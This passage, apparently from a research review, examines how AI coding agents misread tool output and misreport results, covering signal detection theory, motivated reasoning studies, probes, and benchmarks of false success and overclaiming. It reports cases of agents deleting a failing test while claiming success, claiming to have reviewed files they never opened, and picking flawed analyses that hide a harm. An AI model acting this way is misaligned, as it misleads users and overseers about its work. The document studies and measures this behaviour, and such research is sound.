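A careful reader should also move the criterion when failures are rare or false alarms do serious harm, so a moved criterion doesn't prove motivation. In the equal-width version, an impression of strength *x* is *e*<sup>*d′x*</sup> times as probable after a failed run as after a passed one. A reader who sets the criterion at *c* therefore requires a likelihood ratio of at least *e*<sup>*d′c*</sup> in favour of failure. For the reader who gains from a pass, this ratio is about 7.2.

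A reader who only wants to keep the expected cost of errors low should demand a ratio of

[P(pass) / P(fail)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed failure].

If a false alarm and a missed failure are equally bad, a threshold of 7.2 is right when 88% of runs pass. It is also right when half of them pass and a false alarm is 7.2 times as bad as a missed failure. A reader with no stake in the result could produce the same 70% and 2% in either situation.

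The relative harm of the two errors can also push the criterion the other way. If a missed failure is ten times as harmful as a false alarm and half of the runs pass, the best criterion for the neutral reader with the clear display is −0.90. With that criterion, the reader would catch about 99% of failed runs but also call 35% of passed runs failed, which could easily look like a bias towards bad news.

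People do move their criterion in this way. In *You shall not pass*, participants checked IDs for fakes, and the researchers varied how common the fakes were. The frequency of fakes had no detectable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion, and people who saw few fakes were more willing to accept an ID as genuine. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes the effect of reward as the same kind of shift, towards the answer with the larger reward. A shift in the criterion doesn't by itself show whether expectation or reward caused it.

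A misleading display can also shift the criterion. Suppose the neutral reader with 90% hits and 10% false alarms sees test results piped through `tail`. In a quarter of the runs, it relies on the exit code 0 from `tail` and reports a pass regardless of what the log shows. Its hits fall to 67.5% and its false alarms to 7.5%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.89 and a criterion of 0.49.

### Biased perception and biased answers

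Even when a stake clearly shifts the criterion, the reader may have seen the output differently or only answered differently. In an agent, the first is a motivated reading and the second is a misreport. Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart in people by measuring their response times.

In 2019 Yuan Chang Leong and three colleagues showed 30 people in a brain scanner blended images of a face and a scene, and asked which was stronger. A correct answer earned 10 cents. Before each image, a supposed teammate bet on "more face" or "more scene", and the participant won or lost 40 cents depending on whether the bet was right. The bet's payout depended only on the image, so participants earned the most by answering accurately. They still leaned towards the category that would win them the bet. In other rounds an opponent made the bet, and the participant gained if it was wrong. Participants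 then leaned away from the category named in the bet, so having read the word "face" can't explain the lean.

Leong's team then fitted a *drift-diffusion model* to the answers and response times. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence, *x*, which starts at a point *z* and stops when it reaches 0 ("face") or *a* ("scene"). Over each short interval Δ*t*,

change in *x* = *v*Δ*t* + random noise,

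where the drift rate *v* depends on the image. A wish could move the starting point towards one boundary, so that the person needs less evidence to give that answer. The researchers called this a response bias. It could also change the drift rate, so that the same image supplies more evidence for the welcome answer, which they called a perceptual bias. Both make the welcome answer more common. But a head start matters most in quick decisions, whereas a change in drift keeps adding up in slow ones, so the two leave different patterns in the response times.

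The version of the model with both biases fit best. It scored 12,535 (lower is better), compared with 12,546 for a biased drift rate alone, 12,619 for a biased starting point alone and 12,735 for neither, so the biased drift rate accounted for most of the improvement. The brain scans also supported separating the two biases. People with a larger drift bias showed more bias in visual areas that respond to faces and scenes, and people with a larger starting-point bias showed more activity in a region involved in reward.

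However, a biased drift rate doesn't establish motivation. In three experiments in *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, people's expectations about the results of their own actions also biased the drift rate.

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, point out that what looks like a change in perception may instead be a readiness to respond that grows during the decision. They had 20 people follow two moving dots with their eyes and judge which was faster. A correct answer paid 10 cents for one dot and 1 cent for the other. Participants' answers shifted towards the better-paid dot, but their eye movements did not, even though their eye movements had closely matched their judgements when there was no extra reward.

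In another experiment, 60 people searched for digits in visual noise at two locations, one of which usually had the more valuable digits. People tended to look closer to that location. Once Wolf and colleagues accounted for where people looked, they found no difference in how well people detected digits at the two locations. They also showed that making people look at a particular part of an ambiguous picture, such as the figure that can be a B or a 13, changes what they see.

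They conclude that motivation affects where people look and what they say, but not how they perceive what reaches their eyes. But the experiments with ambiguous pictures didn't reward either interpretation, so they show only that gaze could explain the earlier results.

An agent's command log records which files and lines it opened and when it stopped looking, so researchers don't need an eye tracker. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), participants judged whether they were in a state that would bring them gains or one that would bring losses. They couldn't influence which state they were in, and they earned the most by judging accurately. They still needed a smaller share of supporting evidence to conclude that they were in the good state, and they stopped sampling sooner when they reached that conclusion, much like Ditto and Lopez's participants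 with their test strips.

### Why the conclusion is not enough

The search is worth studying because an agent's conclusion often doesn't show whether a prior belief or a motive produced it, as the political scientist Andrew Little argued in 2025. Suppose one agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that its fix works and correctly lowers them to 0.84 to 1 when `test_discount` fails. A second agent starts at 1 to 1, so the failure should lower its odds to 0.21 to 1. But it wants the fix to work and treats the evidence as four times more favourable than it is, so it also ends up at 0.84 to 1, and anyone who sees only the final odds can't tell the two agents apart.

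*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) proposes varying the order of information to detect motivated reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence doesn't affect the final belief. But information that gives people a reason to want a certain conclusion can affect how they treat whatever comes next. Researchers could test agents this way by revealing the agent's stake in the result either before or after the test log. Since a language model may respond to the order of text for other reasons, they would also need a control that varies the position of an equally long passage involving no stake.

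### Identical data with different labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents synthetic data to analyse and changed only the description of what the data were about. The agents could write code, fit statistical models and run further checks before they answered. Yang examined how they worked as well as what they concluded.

| Question | Least plausible label | Neutral label | Most plausible label | True answer |
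|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Yes |
| Did manipulation change the election margin by more than 0.5 points? | United States, 2024 | Country X | Venezuela, 2024 | Yes, by about 0.9 points |
| Is the attacker more likely than not to succeed decisively? | China against Taiwan | State A against State B | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, with probability 0.58 |

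Yang first asked each agent 162 times per question which of two claims was more likely, to confirm that the agents shared these views. All four ranked the claims as the table does, except that GPT-5.6 Sol rated success least likely for the unnamed states. The main experiment used ten versions of each dataset and five runs for each combination of version, label and agent, for a total of 1,800 runs.

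Agents gave the affirmative answer more often when they already considered it plausible. In the medical task, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the exposure caused cancer 84 percentage points more often when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts did not depend on the label when the question was about cancer or a military attack, and did so only to a limited extent when it was about an election.

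The medical data included variables that could mislead an analysis, which helps show how the agents reached their results. A sound analysis adjusts for differences between people from before the exposure, such as age and earlier illness. With these adjustments, exposed people had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of cancer that unexposed people had. The data also included doctor's visits and medicines recorded during follow-up. The exposure may have affected these, so adjusting for them can remove part of its real effect. In these data, doing so shrank the estimate and could even make the exposure look harmless or protective.

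Yang counted the commands each agent ran after it first fitted the correct model. That model's result agreed with what the agent believed when the label was alcohol, but not when it was vaccination, and in the vaccination case all four agents went on to run more commands.

### Reversing the welcome direction

Agents might investigate a vaccine more thoroughly whatever the data show, perhaps because a false alarm about vaccines does more harm. Yang therefore ran a second medical design, with 600 runs, in which the exposure had no effect. The correct model showed no harm, but the flawed adjustment could create a false link with cancer. The correct result was welcome for vaccination and unwelcome for alcohol. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for alcohol and the second for vaccination.

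| Agent | Commands after the correct model, real harm | Commands after the correct model, no effect | Chose the flawed model, real harm | Chose the flawed model, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 1.65 / 1.52 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 17.56 / 14.24 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 3.67 / 3.22 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
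| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 4.80 / 5.14 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The difference in commands between vaccination and alcohol changed direction for every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol, though for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 it was less than half a command in the second design. To roughly separate the influence of the topic from that of an unwelcome result, suppose that the vaccine label adds *s* commands in both designs and an unwelcome result adds *m*. The difference is then *s* + *m* with real harm and *s* − *m* with no effect. For Gemini, *m* is 3.3 and *s* is close to zero. For Claude, *m* is 1.8 and *s* is 1.6, so the topic seems to matter about as much as the unwelcome result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *m* is about −0.1.

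An agent that keeps checking after a surprising result may only be careful, so its choice of final model is better evidence of a motivated reading. Claude chose the flawed model in 66% of the vaccination runs when that model hid a harmful effect, but in none when it would have made one appear. For GLM-5.2, the rates were 72% and zero.

Yang argues that beliefs about how vaccines and alcohol work can't easily explain this pattern. An agent might think that vaccines and alcohol affect doctor's visits differently, but it should then treat the visits the same way in both designs. Another innocent explanation remains, which is that the agent may be using the result to judge the method that produced it. For example, if a thermometer shows 60°C in a living room, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken.

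Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the correct model is the right one to use, and believes there is a 2% chance that the vaccine causes cancer. The correct model finds harm, the flawed one finds none, and exactly one of them is right. The odds in favour of the correct model are then

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 0.05,

so the agent should reject it. If the correct model finds no harm and the flawed one does, the odds become (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.02) ≈ 114, and the agent should keep it. A Bayesian with no wish to protect a belief would therefore switch models just as Claude did. If it were 99% sure of the correct model, the odds in the first case would be about 2 to 1 and it would keep that model in both. So the dispute is partly about how sure the agent should have been. The file that described the data listed the visits and medicines as recorded during follow-up, which is a good reason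 to leave them out.

Claude's verdicts in the second design are another sign of ordinary prior belief. It never chose the flawed model there, and its average estimate was nearly the same for every label. Yet in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs, it concluded that the exposure caused cancer. Its prior belief apparently changed the verdict without changing the analysis. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and the prompt asked for the agent's best causal interpretation, so that conclusion was partly reasonable.

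Clearer instructions reduced the effect of the labels. In the first medical design, GLM-5.2 initially found harm in 12% of vaccination runs. This rose to 28% when Yang told it that the aim was to find the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when Yang also stated explicitly that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The agent found harm in every alcohol run under all three sets of instructions, so the gap fell from 88 to 54 points. Part of the gap therefore depended on the agent being unsure what the user wanted.

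Yang describes the evidence that conclusions follow prior beliefs as strong, and the evidence for motivated reasoning as suggestive. The motive in question is protecting a prior belief rather than finishing the work. Either answer would have ended the task, and agents that kept searching after an unwelcome result did more work. The study therefore provides more evidence about readings driven by expectation than about agents that prefer a result because it lets them stop.

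### A crossed experiment on tool output

Researchers could adapt Yang's reversal for use on test logs and measure the effects with signal detection theory. This design is inferred from the published methods and has no results of its own. It varies three factors independently, giving eight conditions, each with both failed and passed runs.

- **Display:** the clear version names the program that each exit code belongs to and ends with the summary. The cluttered version leaves the code unlabelled and puts the summary among routine messages.
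- **Expected result:** the project's notes state truthfully that 80% of such runs pass, or that 20% do.
- **Convenient result:** in one task the agent has to fix a bug, and a passing test lets it finish. In the other it has to reproduce a bug, and a failing test lets it finish.

The prompt should state the same penalty for each kind of error in both tasks, because otherwise a shift in the agent's criterion could just reflect the penalties. Half of the cluttered displays should wrongly suggest success and the other half failure, so that the layout doesn't favour one result overall.

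The researchers would record how the agent read the output and what it finally reported. To measure the reading, they could pause the run when the log arrives, ask a copy of the agent for the result, and then let the original continue undisturbed.

| Failure | Cluttered display | Change in the expected result | Change in the convenient result | Nothing at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Sensitivity falls | No excess shift | No change | Errors remain |
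| Expectation-driven reading | The excess shift may grow | Criterion moves further than the odds justify | No change | Errors remain if the notes do |
| Motivated reading | The bias may grow | No excess shift | Criterion moves towards the convenient result | Errors disappear |
| Misreport | No change in the reading | No excess shift | The reading stays correct but the report changes | The report matches the reading |

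"Excess shift" is necessary because even an ideal reader would shift its criterion in response to the notes. With a sensitivity of 2.56 and both kinds of error equally bad, its criterion should be 0.54 when 80% of runs pass and −0.54 when 20% do. If the cluttered display lowers sensitivity to 1.35, these values become 1.03 and −1.03. So it is sensible, up to a point, for an agent to rely more on its expectations when the log is hard to read. Ending the task doesn't make a result more likely to be true, so convenience doesn't justify any shift.

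In the control condition, the same model reads the same output with nothing at stake. The simplest way to do this is to give the model the log in a new session and ask whether the tests passed. If it still gets the answer wrong, the stake can't be the cause. If it gets the answer right, the stake is only one possible cause of the original error, because the new session also lacks the agent's earlier work and long history. A second control should therefore keep the whole history but tell the agent that its task ends here whatever the result. An agent that reads the log correctly in the new session but wrongly in this second control has probably been misled by its expectations or distracted by the earlier text.

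The agent's expectations might also differ between the two tasks. An agent trying to reproduce a bug may think a failure is likely, despite the notes. Researchers could check this as Yang did, by asking the agent in separate sessions what it expects, and then adjust the notes until the expectations match.

Strong models may read the clear logs almost perfectly, and then neither number is very informative. If an agent raises no false alarms, *z*(*F*) is infinite. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* avoids this with a standard correction that adds half an event to each count and one to each total, so 0 false alarms in 100 runs become a rate of about 0.5%. But if nearly every condition has a perfect score, the researchers need harder logs.

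The comparison also requires enough logs. With 100 different failed logs and 100 different passed logs per condition, the difference of 0.76 between the neutral reader and the one who gains from a pass would have a margin of error of about 0.39. Repeating the same log at temperature 0 would add little information.

### Probes of a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also get evidence from probes, small programs that predict something about the model from that activity. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from four standard test sets.

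Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with hints towards each option. The hint was a supposed expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a tag in the question's metadata. Mirtaheri and Belkin classed the model's reasoning as motivated if it switched to the hinted option, and as aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. The two can look the same, since in both cases the model may give a plausible argument for the option and never mention the hint. The researchers excluded responses in which a keyword search found a mention of the expert or metadata hints.

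Probes applied after the model finished reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. In one example, a model changed its answer from A to B because of a metadata tag and argued for B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano did not flag the response as motivated, but the probe did.

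Mirtaheri and Belkin used another set of probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen-3-8B on one test set, with an expert's hint, the probes were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy dropped to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But the probes could often recover the hint even when the model had not followed it, so finding the hint in the model's activity doesn't prove that it affected the answer.

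The early predictions were far from certain. When used to distinguish future motivated responses from all others, the probes scored a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.54 to 1.29, lower than that of the invented reader with the cluttered display. A developer could use such a probe to select runs for closer inspection, but not to establish that an agent was biased in any particular run.

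"Motivated" also has a broader meaning in this study than it does for tool output. The models gained nothing by choosing the hinted option, and an expert's opinion is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The probes detected that a hint would change the answer, but they can't show whether the model deferred to the hint, believed it or wanted to please someone. Nobody yet knows whether the probes would work on larger models or on agents reading test logs, where the pressure towards one result is usually less obvious than a planted hint.

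The crossed experiment could supply better examples for training a probe. Researchers could label a reading as motivated if it changed when they changed only which result was convenient, and as expectation-driven if it shifted too far when they changed only the notes. If the probe could tell these cases apart on new logs, that would be evidence that the two biases differ inside the model. For closed models, only the developer or someone with its permission could run this test.

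## When the agent reads the result correctly and reports another

An agent can read a failure correctly and then leave it out of its final report, so a false report does not show that the agent misread anything. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real session in which an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its report to the user listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick beside it. The agent misreported its work, since its own reasoning contradicts that claim.

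Without the reasoning, the same report could have had several explanations. The agent might have overlooked the failing test, or the harness might have shortened the conversation and dropped the part that mentioned it.

### What researchers can compare

A run can leave up to five records: the tool output, the agent's reasoning, its next action, its final report and the true state of the system. Each comparison between these records tests something different.

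| Records that disagree | What the mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| Tool output and true state | The tool misled the agent, so even an accurate account of the output may be false |
| Tool output and reasoning | The agent misread the output |
| Reasoning and final report | The agent misreported what it had read |
| Next action and final report | Probably a misreport, for instance if the agent worked around a failure that its report leaves out |
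| Final report and true state | The report is false, but the cause is unknown |

Comparing an agent's reasoning with its report is the most informative method. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* used it to find doubts that agents had expressed in their reasoning but left out of their reports. But researchers often can't see the reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with agents. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any separate reasoning, and half of those passages were no longer than 40 characters.

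An agent's next action is almost always recorded, but it can be a poor guide to how the agent read a result. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that needed a word-counting tool, correctly told the user that the tool was missing, and carried on with the later steps anyway. Someone who saw only its actions might conclude that it had missed the problem. The failure categories in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) include submitting an answer despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. But a language model assigned these categories, and the presence of evidence in an agent's history doesn't prove that the agent took it into account.

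An omission isn't always a misreport either, because a short summary has to leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions, whether or not the session later needed human correction. Leaving out a file search rarely matters, but the user will draw a different conclusion if the report doesn't mention a deleted test.

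Misreporting is also easier to separate from misreading when the failure is hard to miss, as it was in tests of six models by Zhu and colleagues. With no special instructions about failures, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. When the prompt required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, the rate was 0.8% on identical tool output. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 34.0% to zero. The models could evidently read the output well enough to report it correctly, so most of the false claims were probably misreports rather than misreadings. The required fields may also have made the models read more carefully, but most of the tasks had a single step and an explicit error, so there was little to work out.

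The fabrications that Sethi and colleagues measured are harder to classify, because the model may not have recognised a failure that wasn't signalled.

### Claims that the system's state contradicts

Most measurements of false success compare only the final claim with the true state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this with two benchmarks. In one, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer requests, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and a program then checks whether the database ended up as the task required. Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight models, and 1,730 of those runs had failed.

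Advani used text patterns to sort the failed runs by the agent's closing message. A message counted as a false success if it contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of a problem. It counted as an honest failure if the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person. Advani also read 200 cases and agreed with these labels in 91.5% of them.

AppWorld's agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished, so their reports could be checked without relying on wording. The last row of the table covers only runs with a recorded status from the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

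| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | None |

These figures are shares of failures. Agents completed about 82% of the tau2-bench tasks, so false successes made up only about 6% of all runs. The AppWorld figure comes from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and is weak evidence about current agents.

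On tau2-bench, false successes accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of the two Claude models' and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. On AppWorld, the range was 67% to 89%. The low rate in telecom may be due to the simulated customer, who could check the system's state independently. But telecom was the only domain with such a customer, and it had just 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could also explain the result.

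A mismatch with the database doesn't show which of the four failures occurred. An agent that announces a refund may never have requested it, or may have misread an error after requesting it. The agent may also have completed only part of the task. If a customer asked for two changes and the agent made one, "your reservation has been successfully updated" would be partly true, but the run would still fail and the phrase would match the pattern for false success.

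The sequence of calls gives another clue. In AppWorld, repeatedly reading data without trying to change anything was among the best predictors of a false success. If the task was to send a payment and the agent never tried to send one, there was no payment result to misread. But some tasks only require finding information, and an agent that gets the answer wrong may believe it has finished.

Advani also examined the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model typically reasoned, without checking, that the requested action should have worked, and then told the customer that it had worked. Judging by that reasoning, the model reported what it had concluded, so these were not misreports. They look more like expectation-driven or motivated readings, but the data can't distinguish between those two.

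### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani also asked five language models to judge whether the agent had succeeded in a sample of tau2-bench runs, and measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when the agent's closing message was removed. Giving it the full task specification, including what the agent was supposed to achieve, did not help.

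The judges treated confident language as evidence of completion. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than runs in which it falsely claimed success, although both groups had failed. Developers who used such scores in training could end up penalizing agents for admitting problems.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A person who reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier learns the vocabulary of one kind of work, and its AUROC fell to roughly 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

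The best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. The task was unusually hard because the judge received a list of the agent's calls without their results, so it could not check whether a call had worked.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had similar trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they used to decide whether the log supported claims in agents' reports. They checked 99 of its decisions by hand. Of the 63 claims they found unsupported, the model had accepted 37 as supported. They drew no conclusions from its decisions.

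Newer models can do much better if they check each claim against the record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra coding reports together with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that human annotators had marked. With a procedure that told it what kinds of discrepancy to look for, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The tasks differ too much from Advani's for a direct comparison, but the results show that model judges don't have to rely on tone.

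### Reviews of files the agent never opened

An agent can also claim to have read something that never appeared in its tool output. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure this. The researchers gave twelve models five tasks: a security audit, a release check, and reviews of cloud infrastructure, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each task's collection contained between 100 and 519 files and fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested.

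By a lenient measure, a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool output, including output that a subagent received. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The prompt had asked agents to report how they scoped the review, so the reports that did not mention the gap also failed to answer part of the request.

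The table shows seven of the twelve models. The last three columns cover incomplete runs only.

| Model | Runs touching every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
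| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |

Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from only 40 runs. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary requests.

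Agents that skipped files missed more defects. Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, 76.8%, so honest reports did not come from better reviews, but these agents did tell the user that there was more to check.

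In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 received text from one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. Whether this was a misreport depends on what the agent had tried to open. If it never requested the other 239, there was no output from them to misread. If it printed the whole folder with one command and the harness cut the output short, it might have mistaken the partial output for the complete text, which would be a parsing error. The coverage measure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

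Delegation creates a similar ambiguity, because a main agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may be accurately reporting what it read. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the share of runs that touched every file rose from 43% to 67.5%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reports overall fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

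Overclaiming is defined without reference to what the model knew, so the rates alone can't show whether it recognised that a report was misleading. Some reports are consistent with it having recognised this. In a release check, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. In one run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read every module, "not a sample", although it had missed 46. In another, it said it had read about 100 files in full and used searches to cover the others. The model can evidently describe partial work accurately, but this doesn't show what it believed when it gave the false account. Training that rewards the appearance of completion could explain such claims, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

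Some errors in checking proofs also look as if the model read what it expected to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to check the argument. When the model approved the proof, it often restated the flawed step in corrected form, with the condition that the standard argument would contain. The model had received the text, so missing input did not cause the error. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. They treat this as an interpretation, because the model could also have noticed the flaw and lost track of it before writing the report.

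### Real work and false claims

Yang and colleagues studied reports from SWE-chat in two ways. They first collected cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem, to learn what kinds of false or unsupported claims agents make. They could classify 339 such claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent says the task is complete, but a required part is missing or doesn't work |
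| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The report gives a wrong number, action or test result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about the cause as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A real result belongs to a different file or version |

Yang and colleagues then sampled 435 other reports to estimate how common the problem was, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). This is about twenty times the 1.8% rate of severe overselling that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found in the same public dataset. The two figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any checkable claim that went beyond the evidence, however minor, while the lower figure covers only severe cases.

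In one case, the agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." But the agent had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, so the pull request was unchanged.

The agent probably didn't knowingly hide a failure. When the user pointed out the remaining conflicts, it first pushed to another branch name, which also left the pull request unchanged, and only later found the fork. This suggests it still misunderstood where the changes belonged. It may have misread the push command's output, or assumed the branch was right and never checked. The published account doesn't show which.

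Other cases can be matched to the four failures with varying confidence.

| What the agent reported | What its records showed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Its checks were "All clean" | It had filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, down to a line saying that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied | Parsing error |
| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The health check named an older version | Parsing error or expectation-driven reading |
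| An audio component carried no sound | A delegated assessment had said only that it might not | Misreport of how certain the finding was |
| A plugin should start normally | It had passed a test with a stand-in for the real program | Can't be assigned |

The linter case closely resembles the test run piped through `tail`. "No fixes applied" can mean that there was nothing to fix or that the linter left faults unfixed, and the agent's filter had removed the lines that would have shown which. A later check found a formatting error. The agent may still have read the output as "all clean" partly because that was the convenient result.

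Correcting an unfaithful report took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. If nobody challenges a false report, a later agent may rely on it as a record of the work.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Some misreports may arise because an agent describes what it intended to do instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' stated plans with their commands and final reports in 2,327 sessions that contained all three. Overall, the reports were no closer to the plans than to the commands. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

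Suppose the agent working on the shop plans to fix the discount code, run all twelve tests and update the documentation. It fixes the code but runs only `test_discount`, which passes. If it then reports that all twelve tests pass, it has misreported the run even though it read the one result correctly. The claim could come from the plan still in its prompt, much as Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own earlier calculation instead of its tool's result.

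The evidence for this is indirect. The comparison reduced every plan, log and report to a sequence of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing or executing, so it can't show whether any particular claim was false. The model that extracted the plans also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text. A direct test would give agents the same work history with different plans at the start and count how often they report a planned step they never carried out.

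## Tool output that resists misreading

A clearer log can help an agent that misread the last one, but it won't help an agent that read the failure correctly and left it out of its report. The table matches the main remedies with the failures they address. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on agents, while others are inferences from research on people and their instruments.

| Remedy | What it mainly treats | Evidence |
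|---|---|---|
| One overall result, labelled exit codes and test counts | Parsing errors | Inferred from human factors research |
| Showing a report in full if it fits | Parsing errors | Tested on chemistry questions |
| A required line stating whether the tool returned a usable value | Unsignalled failures | Tested, but only on unusable results |
| A second model that reviews each tool result | Unsignalled failures | Tested on database queries |
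| Instructions to compare or verify results | Plausible but wrong results | Tested on right and wrong results |
| Clearer instructions for an analysis | Expectation-driven and motivated readings | Tested on one model |
| A pass condition and a number of runs fixed in advance | Expectation-driven and motivated readings | Inferred from statistics and from research on people |
| A completion check run by the harness | Motivated readings and misreports | Tested mostly in combination with other checks |

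### A better record of the test run

The agent that checked its fix to the online shop received this:

```
$ pytest | tail -3
=================== short test summary info ===================
FAILED tests/test_cart.py::test_discount - assert 90 == 100
================= 1 failed, 11 passed in 0.81s ================
[exit code: 0]
```

A wrapper, a small program that runs a command for the agent and formats what comes back, could have returned this instead:

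```
result:     FAILED
command:    pytest
exit code:  1 (from pytest: some tests failed)
tests:      12 found, 12 run, 11 passed, 1 failed, 0 skipped
failure:    tests/test_cart.py::test_discount
            assert 90 == 100
log:        shortened; full text in test-run.log
```

| Field | Where the wrapper gets it | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `result` | The exit code and the test counts together | Going by whichever signal comes last or suits the agent |
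| `command` | The command it ran | Applying the result to tests that were not part of the run |
| `exit code` | pytest, before any other program runs | Taking the 0 from `tail` for pytest's |
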